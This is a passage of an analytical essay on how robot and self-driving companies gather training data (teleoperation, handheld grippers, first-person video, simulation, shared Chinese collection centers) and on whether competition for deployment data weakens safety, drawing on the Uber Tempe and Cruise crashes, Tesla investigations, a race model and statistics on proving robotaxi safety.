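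Teleoperation records exactly the camera views and joint movements that the robot's policy will use. The main drawback of collecting this data in replica rooms is that the work is staged. Zhang Yufeng, who runs the robot company Wujie Dongli, told Yicai (第一财经) that operators there work slowly because they have no production targets, and that the rooms lack the randomness of real ones.

### Handheld grippers

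Developers can also collect training data without a robot. A person does the task using a Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), a handheld gripper with a camera on it. The device records video, the gripper's movements and how wide it opens. Developers can then use these recordings to train a robot that has a matching gripper.

Collecting demonstrations without a robot is much faster than teleoperation, especially for humanoids. In an experiment in *HumanoidUMI* (2026), a novice had ten minutes to record demonstrations of walking across a room to deliver coffee. The novice produced 61 valid demonstrations with the robot-free equipment and one by teleoperation. On two tasks without walking, the robot-free method was about 2.2 times as fast as teleoperation.

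*HiFi-UMI* (2026), from the company Simple AI, provides the best evidence that handheld recordings can replace teleoperation. The researchers adapted three models to a robot's tasks, once with handheld recordings and once with teleoperation data. The success rates of the two versions differed by 2.5, 3.1 and 0.6 percentage points, and neither method was better for all three models. Each version made about 160 attempts, so the test could have missed a real difference of several points. But the teleoperation data came from the test room and the handheld data didn't, which should have favored teleoperation.

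A person with a handheld gripper can look for a policy's weak spots without a robot. In *HIL-UMI* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the current policy receives the same images as the person doing the task and predicts ten possible movements. If the person does something very different, the software flags the moment, and the person records another example from there. On a table-clearing task, collecting data this way was 5.6 times as fast per frame as correcting a real robot, and the resulting policy scored about five points higher, though the researchers ran only ten trials per task. Because the policy never moves anything, the method also can't show how one mistake leads to another, as when a robot nudges a cup and then reaches for where it used to be.

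Most of these devices record little about contact and force, which *OmniUMI* (2026) calls their central limitation. The paper also lists Generalist AI among the companies that collect data without robots. If most of Generalist's half a million hours of data came from such devices, the company built its data lead with money and equipment rather than a deployed fleet.

### First-person video

Video from head-mounted cameras can be cheaper still, because the wearers may be doing their normal jobs. Software estimates the position of their hands and converts it into robot movements. One public collection, Egocentric-100K, has about 100,000 hours of video from 14,228 workers, mostly in factories. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that all public robot datasets together total about 20,000 hours.

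Ma and colleagues trained one model on 5,000 hours of first-person video and another on 5,000 hours of robot data, then gave both the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. On unfamiliar tasks, the video model's error in predicting robot movements was about 20% lower. On familiar tasks, the two models had similar errors. The video model may have done better partly because video contains more action per hour. In the 100-hour versions of the datasets, the video had about 45,000 separate examples and the robot data had about 8,000.

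*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) found a similar advantage in simulated tests of whole tasks. A model trained on 1,000 hours of video succeeded 48.2% of the time in unfamiliar scenes, compared with 45.6% for one trained on 5,000 hours of robot data.

But video teaches some parts of a movement much better than others. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) increased the amount of human video a hundredfold while keeping the robot data constant. Error in predicting the position of a real robot's wrists fell by about 20%, but predictions of wrist rotation and finger movement didn't consistently improve. In simulation, the success rates of the two models tested rose by only five or six percentage points.

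Researchers disagree about whether robot data is still necessary. *HumanEgo* (2026) reports 65% success after training on 30 minutes of teleoperation and 95% after training on 30 minutes of human video, and advises developers not to pay for teleoperation. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites an earlier study, DexWild, in which too much human data relative to robot data made the policy worse. The method in *HumanEgo* represents a task similarly whether a hand or a gripper performs it, which may explain the different results.

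### Simulation and learned world models

Once engineers have built a simulator, extra demonstrations require little more than computing time. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes a policy trained only on simulated demonstrations, drawn from a set of 1.7 million. It succeeded in 79.2% of real-world attempts to pick up and place objects, compared with 39.2% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data. The data explains only part of this gap, because another policy that learned from simulation but used the design of the older π0 reached 46.5%. When tested on real doors, the robot opened them in only two of nine attempts, partly because of hardware faults.

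In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid averaged 46.7% success on three tasks after 100 real demonstrations of each and 43.3% after 100 simulated ones, so a simulated demonstration was almost as useful as a real one. The developers could make many more simulated demonstrations, and with 800 the humanoid reached 66.7%. That is still far below the 97% or more that Paxton thinks most real jobs require.

A learned world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change, so developers can use it as a simulator or build a policy on it. Tesla trains its own on fleet recordings, but a rival can start with a public video generator. Ma and colleagues started with Wan 2.2. After they trained it on robot demonstrations, it succeeded 40% of the time with familiar objects and never with unfamiliar ones. When they trained it on first-person video before the same demonstrations, it succeeded 92.5% of the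 time with familiar objects and 90% with unfamiliar ones. The model needed more than general video, but the additional data didn't have to come from a robot fleet.

### Open datasets

The Beijing center has released some of its recordings as RoboMIND. Version 2.0 contains 310,000 recordings from six types of two-armed robot, more than 1,000 hours in all (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *RoboMIND 2.0*). Only about 12,000 of the recordings include touch data. RoboMIND passed 20 million downloads in September 2026, though that number doesn't show how many developers use it.

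Other open datasets come from real homes. BitRobot's *HIW500* (2026) has more than 500 hours of a teleoperated Unitree G1 humanoid doing chores, such as restocking a fridge, in Southeast Asian homes. *RDT2* (2026) offers over 10,000 hours of handheld recordings from more than 100 households. Open data isn't always free for business use, and BitRobot asks anyone who needs commercial rights to contact it.

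A market leader can download these datasets too, so they don't remove its lead. But a newcomer with no recordings gains much more from 10,000 hours of data than a company that already has 500,000 hours.

### Entering self-driving with a small fleet

Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads, almost all with test drivers, when it opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. A fleet of 1,000 test cars, each covering 200 miles a day, could drive that far in 100 days. Paying 1,000 test drivers is expensive, but 20 million miles is a much lower barrier than Musk's 10 billion. The comparison applies only to a service like Waymo's, which uses detailed maps and lidar and operates in a limited area.

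A company without a large fleet may be able to collect data from cars that other firms sell. Wayve, in London, developed its software with a small test fleet and then signed an agreement with Nissan, which plans to sell cars with Wayve's software from the 2027 financial year. Nvidia and Mobileye also supply carmakers. If the contracts let a supplier use recordings from customers' cars, it could get data from as many cars as Tesla does by working with several carmakers. The data would cover supervised miles, but not the driverless miles that Waymo considers irreplaceable.

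Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks, relies mainly on simulation. A simulator can repeat a known danger thousands of times with small changes, but engineers still need real driving to discover dangers they haven't thought of and to check that the simulated ones are realistic.

### China's shared collection centers

China had more than 70 robot training grounds operating by the end of June 2026, and another 46 planned or under construction, according to figures cited by Zhang. Many have public support. The Beijing center uses over 70% of its capacity for outside clients, including robot companies and research institutions, and has delivered nearly 30,000 hours to them.

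Dozens of Chinese robot makers can order recordings from the same shared centers and compete on their hardware and models, whereas Tesla makes the machines, collects the data and keeps it. In the economic models where firms can buy data, gaps between leaders and followers tend to narrow or close more quickly, so the shared centers should make it harder for one robot maker to dominate.

However, the center mainly produces data for clients, to whom it has delivered nearly 30 times as many hours as RoboMIND 2.0 makes public. Data companies could also become powerful themselves. One of the largest, Mifeng Technology, belongs to the robot maker AgiBot, and AgiBot's competitors might hesitate to depend on Mifeng for data.

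### The dispute over a million hours

Mifeng says it has produced more than a million hours of data without robots. Its head, Yao Maoqing, told Huanqiu that the company aims to collect 10 million hours in 2026 with about 10,000 devices, 60% to 70% of them without robots. He still wants two to three million hours from real robots because he considers that data essential for putting robots to work.

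Such totals are hard to interpret. According to Zhang, the brokerage GF Securities estimated that the whole world had less than 5% of the 10 million hours of data needed for practical robots. That is under 500,000 hours, less than half of what Mifeng alone claims, so the two must be counting different things. Totals also depend heavily on filtering. Yuan and colleagues kept fewer than 1,900 of about 18,000 hours of raw human video.

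In 虎嗅网's *拆解具身的100万小时* (2026), a panel discussion on a Chinese technology site, Peng Pai of the street-cleaning robot company Cowa said that nobody can yet verify or refute the claim that robots need a million hours of data. Many such estimates just convert the amount of text that language models use into hours. He added that 100 kilometers on an empty road might teach a robot almost nothing, while a plastic bag near a busy market could show that its lidar and cameras give conflicting readings of soft obstacles. Xia said it wasn't yet clear whether training on so much data would produce good models. His doubt is more convincing because his center sells data by the hour.

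Some evidence suggests that more hours of data help. In *HiFi-UMI*, error in predicting movements fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.268, so ten times the data cuts the error by 46%. But those experiments used thousands of hours, not millions, and prediction error is only a rough guide to how well a robot works.

### What rivals still can't easily replace

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of training with and without a fleet's own experience. A policy trained only on human demonstrations scored 76% overall and 68% on the four longest tasks, while one that also learned from their 16 robots scored 95% and 91%. Some of that gap may come from the training method, which also differed, since two other methods that learned from robots' attempts averaged only 85%. A policy's own failures are therefore very useful training data, but a rival can collect them on its own robots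 until they become too rare for a small fleet to gather.

Contact forces are hard for everyone to record. Lian He of the data company Lightwheel told 虎嗅网 that sensors can drift and that a glove with sensors changes how an object feels to the wearer. Deployed robots without touch sensors don't record touch, so a laboratory with good sensors could have better force data than a company with thousands of warehouse robots. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) notes that real-robot recordings also reflect delays and hardware limits, which a developer can measure on a few copies of its own robot.

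Data from customers' sites is the hardest to replace. Lian He thinks a general model with a little local data may be enough for some tasks, but raising success from 60% to 99.9% still takes many difficult cases and feedback. Xi Yue, a co-founder of the robot maker Robotera, told 第一财经 that robots may need to score about 70 out of 100 before customers will let several in, and can then improve to 90 or 100 on the job. Robotera took months to expand from a first trial with one parcel company, but Xi Yue expects similar sites to take weeks in future.

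If that is right, substitutes for fleet data can get a newcomer to its first customers, but the leader will install robots at each new site faster. The newcomer can catch up without matching the leader's total hours, but it needs enough customers who will accept a less reliable robot while it learns, and it may have to offer them a low price.

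## Whether competition for deployment data weakens safety

A customer may accept a less reliable robot from a newcomer in exchange for a low price, which lets the newcomer learn at the customer's site. People who walk past the robot are also exposed to its mistakes, but they don't get the lower price. Similarly, a company keeps what it learns from running its cars on public roads, while some of the harm from the cars' mistakes may fall on cyclists. A company may therefore deploy machines before the service is profitable, and before they are as safe as a few more months of testing could make them.

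### What a mile is worth, and to whom

Here is how this can happen, using invented numbers. Suppose each mile of a new robotaxi service loses $1.00 after fares but yields data worth $1.50 in later profits. Each mile also causes $1.00 of expected harm, which is the chance of a crash multiplied by its cost. The company pays 40% of that harm through insurance, settlements and fines. It gains $1.50 − $1.00 − $0.40 = $0.10 a mile, so it deploys the cars. Counting all of the harm, society loses $1.00 + $1.00 − $1.50 = $0.50 a mile.

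Now suppose the lessons are worth another $0.80 a mile to other people, for example because rivals learn about a danger before their own cars encounter it. Society then gains $0.30 a mile.

| Share of harm the company pays | Value of the lessons to others | Company's gain per mile | Society's gain per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Nothing | $0.10 | −$0.50 |
| 40% | $0.80 | $0.10 | $0.30 |
| 100% | Nothing | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
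| 100% | $0.80 | −$0.50 | $0.30 |

Full liability stops the harmful service, but it also stops the useful one, because the company can't charge other people for what they learn. Sharing lessons could also keep the company's cars off the road. If it helped rivals catch up and cut the value of the data to the company from $1.50 to $1.30, the company would lose $0.10 on each mile driven.

The same incentive affects when a company launches. If six more months of testing would cut expected harm from $1.00 to $0.40 a mile, the company would save only $0.24 of that $0.60 reduction. It will launch now if it expects to lose more than that to a rival by waiting.

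A company's incentive to hurry depends on how much its executives think the data is worth, so a company that wrongly expects its data lead to win most of the market has the same reason to hurry as one that is right. Some of the $1.50 may also be profit taken from rivals, which benefits the company but not society.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competitors that can move faster by skipping precautions. The paper focuses on very powerful AI but suggests the model also fits other technology races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

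Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing to a rival.

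Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, s is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

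Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster when e is 1.

| Teams | μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team has a reason to cut precautions if it leads and can see a rival close behind, or if it knows it is weak. The race is safer when skill matters more relative to risk-taking. It is also usually safer with fewer teams, which would be one advantage of a concentrated market.

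The model fits robotaxis poorly in several ways. It has only one prize, but Waymo and Tesla can both stay in business. It also has a single chance of disaster, while their cars have many crashes, most of them minor. A disaster in the model is equally bad for every team, but a real crash mainly hurts the people in it. The model also leaves out regulators' power to take away a company's permit.

Armstrong and colleagues don't include a penalty for the team that causes the disaster, but it is easy to add one. If that team also loses F, the same balance gives

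s = (F + μ(1 + F)/n) / (e + F)

With μ and e at 1 and a penalty as large as the prize (F = 1), teams in a two-team race take every precaution, and teams in a five-team race raise their safety from 0.2 to 0.7. Visible crashes could therefore make a race much safer, provided the company at fault pays. The finding about information concerns capabilities, not crashes, so it doesn't support keeping crash reports secret.

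### Uber's test cars in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It variously classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It recognized that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for braking to prevent it. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe. The car's operator was looking down, and her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

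Uber had removed several safeguards, including the Volvo's own emergency braking. Uber's system switched it off because the two systems' radars interfered with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritize between their commands. In simulations of 20 ways the woman might have moved, Volvo's braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber and Volvo solved both problems before testing resumed nine months later.

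About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A new tablet made it easier to record events, but the remaining operator had to use it while watching the road. Uber told investigators that the change let it run more test cars. With the same staff, it could at most have doubled its testing hours. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including Cruise, used two operators, so competition hadn't forced everyone to make the same cut.

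Uber's testing in Tempe is the clearest case of a company accepting more risk to get more test driving. Its center there existed to test the self-driving software and provide data for improving it. Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars the previous November, so the cars earned no fares and the only benefit of each mile was what Uber learned from it.

But the Uber crash is weaker evidence of a race for rare and valuable data. The cars mainly drove an 11.2-mile loop that operators had already completed thousands of times, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. Although repeating one loop is a reasonable way to compare software versions, it is a poor way to find situations that no rival has recorded. Uber may have been more eager to show progress than to collect data its rivals lacked.

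The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* names the operator's distraction as the probable cause and attributes Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision to its inadequate safety culture. The investigators did not blame competition. Uber had no formal safety plan for its self-driving unit and rarely reviewed the videos from inside its cars. A company without rivals could have the same failings, although a rush to test more cars would make them more dangerous.

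### Cruise in San Francisco

In August 2023, California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, after a collision with a fire engine, the state's motor-vehicle department asked it to halve its fleet. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car did not detect that she was underneath and dragged her more than 20 feet while trying to pull over.

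According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2024), Cruise employees summarized the crash for NHTSA the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon also omitted it. NHTSA received the full video the same day, but Cruise didn't correct the omission in its next report, ten days after the crash.

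Investigators disagreed about intent. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, found no deliberate deception and blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The admission is more convincing than the law firm's finding, because a company has little reason to accept such a charge if the evidence is weak.

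The law firm's report contains some evidence of haste. The day after the crash, safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet, and the chief executive and chief operating officer said no. But the report also describes leaders preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the original collision. They were protecting Cruise's reputation, and nothing in the official findings suggests that they kept the cars running to collect data. General Motors had told investors in 2021 that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, and that prospect was reason enough to expand quickly.

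Cruise paid a criminal fine of $500,000 and, under NHTSA's consent order, a civil penalty of $1.5 million, both trivial compared with what GM had spent on the company. Cruise also amended four other crash reports that had left out details of how its software behaved.

Losing permission to operate was far more expensive. *NHTSA: Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty* (Chapman, 2024) reports that California suspended Cruise's driverless permit, saying that its cars endangered the public, and that Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide. Cruise also lost its leaders and about a quarter of its staff (Fortune, 2024). The case shows that regulators can impose a penalty large enough to change a company's decisions. It also shows why a company might hide a crash to avoid such a penalty, and larger penalties strengthen that incentive.

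### Investigations of Tesla

Tesla's driver assistance doesn't fit the per-mile example well, because customers pay for it. Tesla would have good reason to sell the software even if the cars recorded no data, so its large supervised mileage isn't evidence that it takes risks to collect data.

Collecting data from cars that customers supervise relies on those customers to prevent crashes, which becomes a problem as the software improves. The NTSB's Uber report cites research showing that people monitor an automated system less well when it rarely fails. The agency had already named inattention and overreliance on automation as causes of two crashes involving Teslas running Autopilot, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Culver City, California, in 2018. If better software makes drivers less attentive, a company can collect more supervised miles while driver supervision, the main safeguard,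 gets weaker.

Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's warnings to inattentive drivers, after an NHTSA investigation. NHTSA began investigating FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another investigation, covering almost 2.9 million cars, into reports that cars using FSD had run red lights or driven into the wrong lane. These cases concern the product's safety and don't address Tesla's reasons for releasing it.

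Courts can also make Tesla pay for crashes in which a human was supposed to be supervising. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 Autopilot crash and the driver 67% responsible. Tesla's share is close to the 40% in the per-mile example, but the jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. One verdict can't establish what Tesla pays for an average crash.

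On 3 September 2026, the day Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab robotaxi in Austin, NHTSA also opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards. The Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) examines how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to the car. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and regulators often check the paperwork only after a launch, so the timing of the audit doesn't necessarily mean that Tesla rushed.

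In October, NHTSA began reviewing a petition over alleged speeding by Tesla's robotaxis in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes, and the petitioner's evidence was three links to videos. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

The crash reports raise a smaller concern about candor. In two of the five crashes where a remote operator was driving, Tesla left the operator out of the form's driver field, according to Motorhead. The written descriptions mentioned the operator, so Tesla disclosed more than Cruise had, but anyone counting remote-operator crashes from the form fields alone would have missed those two.

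There is also some evidence of caution. Tesla kept safety monitors in its Austin cars at first, and so gave up driverless miles, the kind of data it lacked most. None of the official documents shows that Tesla launched before it was ready because it wanted data.

### The cost of waiting

Delaying self-driving cars for extra testing leads to more deaths if human drivers are more dangerous than the cars that would replace them. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organization RAND, makes this argument by comparing allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Across hundreds of scenarios, starting early almost always saved more lives in the first years and always did over several decades. In many scenarios, the long-term difference was more than half a million lives.

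The argument against delaying deployment is stronger if cars improve through driving, because a delay also postpones the improvement. Part of what the company learns in the per-mile example then benefits the public as well, since the next version of the software injures fewer people.

But Kalra and Groves's argument applies only to cars that are already somewhat safer than people. Uber's software in Tempe didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and Uber relied on its operators to catch such failures. A company also has options besides deploying or waiting. When Uber resumed testing, it used two operators, alerts for inattention, a top speed of 25 mph and a one-mile loop. These precautions slowed its learning but made testing much less dangerous to other people.

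A serious crash can also delay safer cars from other companies. Toyota suspended its own tests on public roads after the crash in Tempe. If one company's mistake turns the public or regulators against all self-driving cars, some of the harm falls on its rivals, so the company has less reason to be careful than the industry would like.

Supporters of the companies argue that customers and regulators already reward safety. Waymo has the best published injury record and the most driverless miles, while Uber and Cruise, which had the most notorious crashes, left the business. This is encouraging, but both companies had other problems, and it takes a very visible failure to produce such a strong reaction. A car that is 20% more dangerous than its rival could operate for a long time before passengers noticed.

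### Remote workers in the living room

Home robots provide better evidence that companies deploy early to get data. Tau Robotics began a cleaning service in San Francisco in the summer of 2026, at $30 an hour. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that the trial is open to 1,000 households and that each robot costs $50,000 to make. Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, reports that a person at a central location steers each robot with some help from AI, and that Tau usually sends two robots to a home.

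If the $30 covers both robots, each brings in $15 an hour, less than San Francisco's minimum wage, and Tau still has to pay for the van, repairs and the robot itself. The service almost certainly loses money. *Самый дешевый андроид-уборщик в мире* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site SecurityLab, describes the homes as a training ground for Tau's AI. Tau might also be testing demand or trying to impress investors, but data is a much more plausible motive here than in the Cruise case.

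Because a person controls the robot, the immediate danger is more to privacy than to physical safety. SecurityLab reports that the cameras film the rooms and what the residents do, and that customers can't switch them off during a cleaning. The customer who books the service gets a cheap cleaning in return, but a child, guest or flatmate may be filmed without agreeing to it.

Such recordings can leak. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2022 that contract workers in Venezuela who labeled images from test versions of iRobot's Roomba had posted some of them in private online groups, including one of a woman on a toilet. The people whose homes the robots recorded had agreed to share data, but surely not to have it posted online. A privacy leak is also harder to trace than a car crash, so the company is less likely to face consequences.

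Companies can limit what a robot's remote operators see. When 1X began taking orders for its NEO home robot in October 2025, it said that owners would have to approve remote control, could mark areas off-limits and could have people blurred in the operator's view. Blurring may remove detail that makes a recording useful for training, for instance when a robot has to learn to hand someone a cup. A company that competes on data therefore has a reason to collect more than the robot needs to do its job, unless customers choose the more private robot.

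Robot makers are less able to shift harm onto strangers when they sell to factories and warehouses. The buyer is usually a company that must answer for injuries to its workers, so it can demand fences, tests and proof of reliability before the robot arrives. Investors can still pressure robot makers to hurry. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company. He alleged that it had fired him after he warned that its robots could fracture a human skull, and that it had weakened a safety plan it had shown to investors. Figure denied this and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Even if Gruendel's allegations are true, they mainly concern money and speed rather than competition for data.

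## What large fleets change: proof of safety, shared failures and dependence

Outsiders can judge a self-driving car's safety by counting crashes, but the worst crashes are so rare that a small fleet may go years without one, even if its cars are dangerous. A large fleet produces an informative record much sooner. But its machines share the same faults, and cities, factories and armies may come to depend on the company that controls them.

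### How many miles it takes

Suppose a fleet's cars kill people at a constant rate of λ deaths per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then e^(−λn). If that chance is below 5% for some value of λ, a record with no deaths rules out that value with 95% confidence. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the highest rate still consistent with the record is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

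Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) did essentially this calculation for the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles without a death. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* gives a rate of 1.10 for 2025, which lowers the distance to 273 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the distance to 303 million miles, though first quarters usually have low rates.

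The table shows how far a fleet would have to drive without a single event to prove that it does better than human drivers. It assumes that each car drives 60,000 miles a year, slightly more than Waymo's average of about 52,000 (a little over 4 million miles a week across roughly 4,000 cars). The death rate is national, and the other rates are Waymo's estimates for human drivers where it operates.

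| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without an event | Time for 4,000 cars | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.011 | 273 million | 14 months | 45 years |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 3 weeks | 2.4 years |
| Crash with any airbag deployed | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 3 days | 4 months |
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1 day | 7 weeks |

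Real fleets have crashes, so they need more miles than this. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, almost the distance in the first row. But *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had already been in two fatal crashes by 127 million miles. The cars were not directly responsible for either crash, but if both count, the 3 in the rule becomes 6.3 and the distance rises to about 570 million miles.

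Proving that a self-driving fleet is less deadly than human drivers can take billions of miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet 20% less deadly than human drivers would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving that it is safer. By the same formula, a fleet half as deadly would need about 1.1 billion. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who studies self-driving safety, has given two estimates of the distance Waymo needs, 1 billion miles and 2 billion. Waymo's director of safety research, Trent Victor, agrees that the company hasn't driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

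### Waymo's safety comparison

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers covers 56.7 million miles, and its regular updates use the same methods. Waymo counts every crash involving one of its driverless cars, whoever is at fault. It estimates the human crash rate from police reports and mileage in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighborhoods where its own cars drive most.

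Up to June 2026, Waymo's cars had three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Allowing for chance in such a small count, that is a reduction of at least 85%. Crashes with any injury were 82% less frequent. For this comparison, Waymo raises the human figure because drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be 74%.

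The improvement is greatest for the crashes a careful driver can do most to prevent. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, but 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found a similar pattern in *Rise of the machines*. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

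Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, read hundreds of crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. These judgments are subjective, but the method differs from Waymo's, and both methods showed a large reduction.

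Critics have several good objections. About half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transportation technology center, told Zipper that Waymo drives mostly on slow streets. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 6% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 45 mph or more, compared with at least 37% of human drivers' crashes, even with freeways excluded. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants to know how much remote staff contribute to Waymo's safety record. These objections make the exact percentages uncertain, but the combined effects would have to be enormous to account for the whole reduction from 58 serious crashes to three.

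The evidence on deaths is too limited to show whether Waymo's cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, divided Waymo's miles by its fatal crashes and got a worse rate than the national one. But the national rate counts a death once even if two cars collide, while Waymo's count includes any fatal crash that one of its cars is in. This difference makes Waymo look worse than it is, and two fatal crashes are too few to establish a rate.

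A July 2026 report from Hunter College shows how misleading such small numbers can be. Based on three Waymo crashes, it claimed that the company's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's taxi and ride-hailing drivers. In one of the three, a human driver doing 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light, and one of those cars bumped an empty Waymo (Miller, 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*). Without that crash, the two rates would have been about equal. The researchers later retracted the comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data (Nessen, 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*).

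### A test that only the leader could pass

If regulators required statistical proof about deaths before granting a driverless permit, they would protect the leader from nearly all competition. A newcomer with 100 cars would need 45 years to drive enough miles, and it couldn't start without the permit. Miles driven with a human supervisor in the car wouldn't be a good substitute, because they measure the software and the human together.

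Even Waymo might fail this test if its mileage count restarted after each major software update. Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" in this way because an old record may not apply to a new version. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need 68 weeks without a death to pass the test with each version, and it would probably want to replace the software before then.

A test based on serious injuries would be much easier for newcomers. A company with 1,000 cars could drive the required 14 million miles in about three months. Tesla's 10 million autonomous miles are not quite enough, even if all of them were driverless and nobody was seriously hurt. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.3 serious crashes per million miles, above the human rate of 0.21 in Waymo's areas. At its recent pace, Tesla could drive the remaining miles within weeks. Statistical proof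 is therefore a high barrier to entry if regulators focus on deaths, but a fairly low one if they accept evidence based on serious injuries.

But injuries are an imperfect guide to deaths. Liu suspects that robotaxi passengers are less likely to wear seat belts, which could make a given crash deadlier. A machine that rarely crashes can also respond terribly to a crash, as Cruise's car did when it dragged a pedestrian.

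Companies can also provide evidence that doesn't depend on the size of their fleet. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation, tests of particular scenarios and limited pilot services. Waymo itself uses a safety case to decide whether software is ready. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is reasonable. Waymo uses crash statistics afterwards to check that the process worked. A small company can write a safety case, but outsiders find it harder to check than a count of crashes.

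Test miles can then add to engineers' existing confidence in a car. The post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, which revisits Kalra and Paddock's problem, recommends this approach but warns that the conclusion depends heavily on how confident the engineers were at the start. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that a car is ten times less deadly than human drivers and a 10% chance that it is three times more deadly. After 27 million miles without a death, the chance that it is the deadlier kind falls from 10% to between 4% and 5%. If they had started at 50%, it would still be about 30%. Good engineering evidence can therefore replace a lot of driving, but only if regulators trust it.

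### When every car has the same fault

Even hundreds of millions of miles may provide little evidence about a failure that affects every car at once. The rule of three treats each mile as a separate trial, but no number of ordinary miles tests how a fleet would respond to an earthquake.

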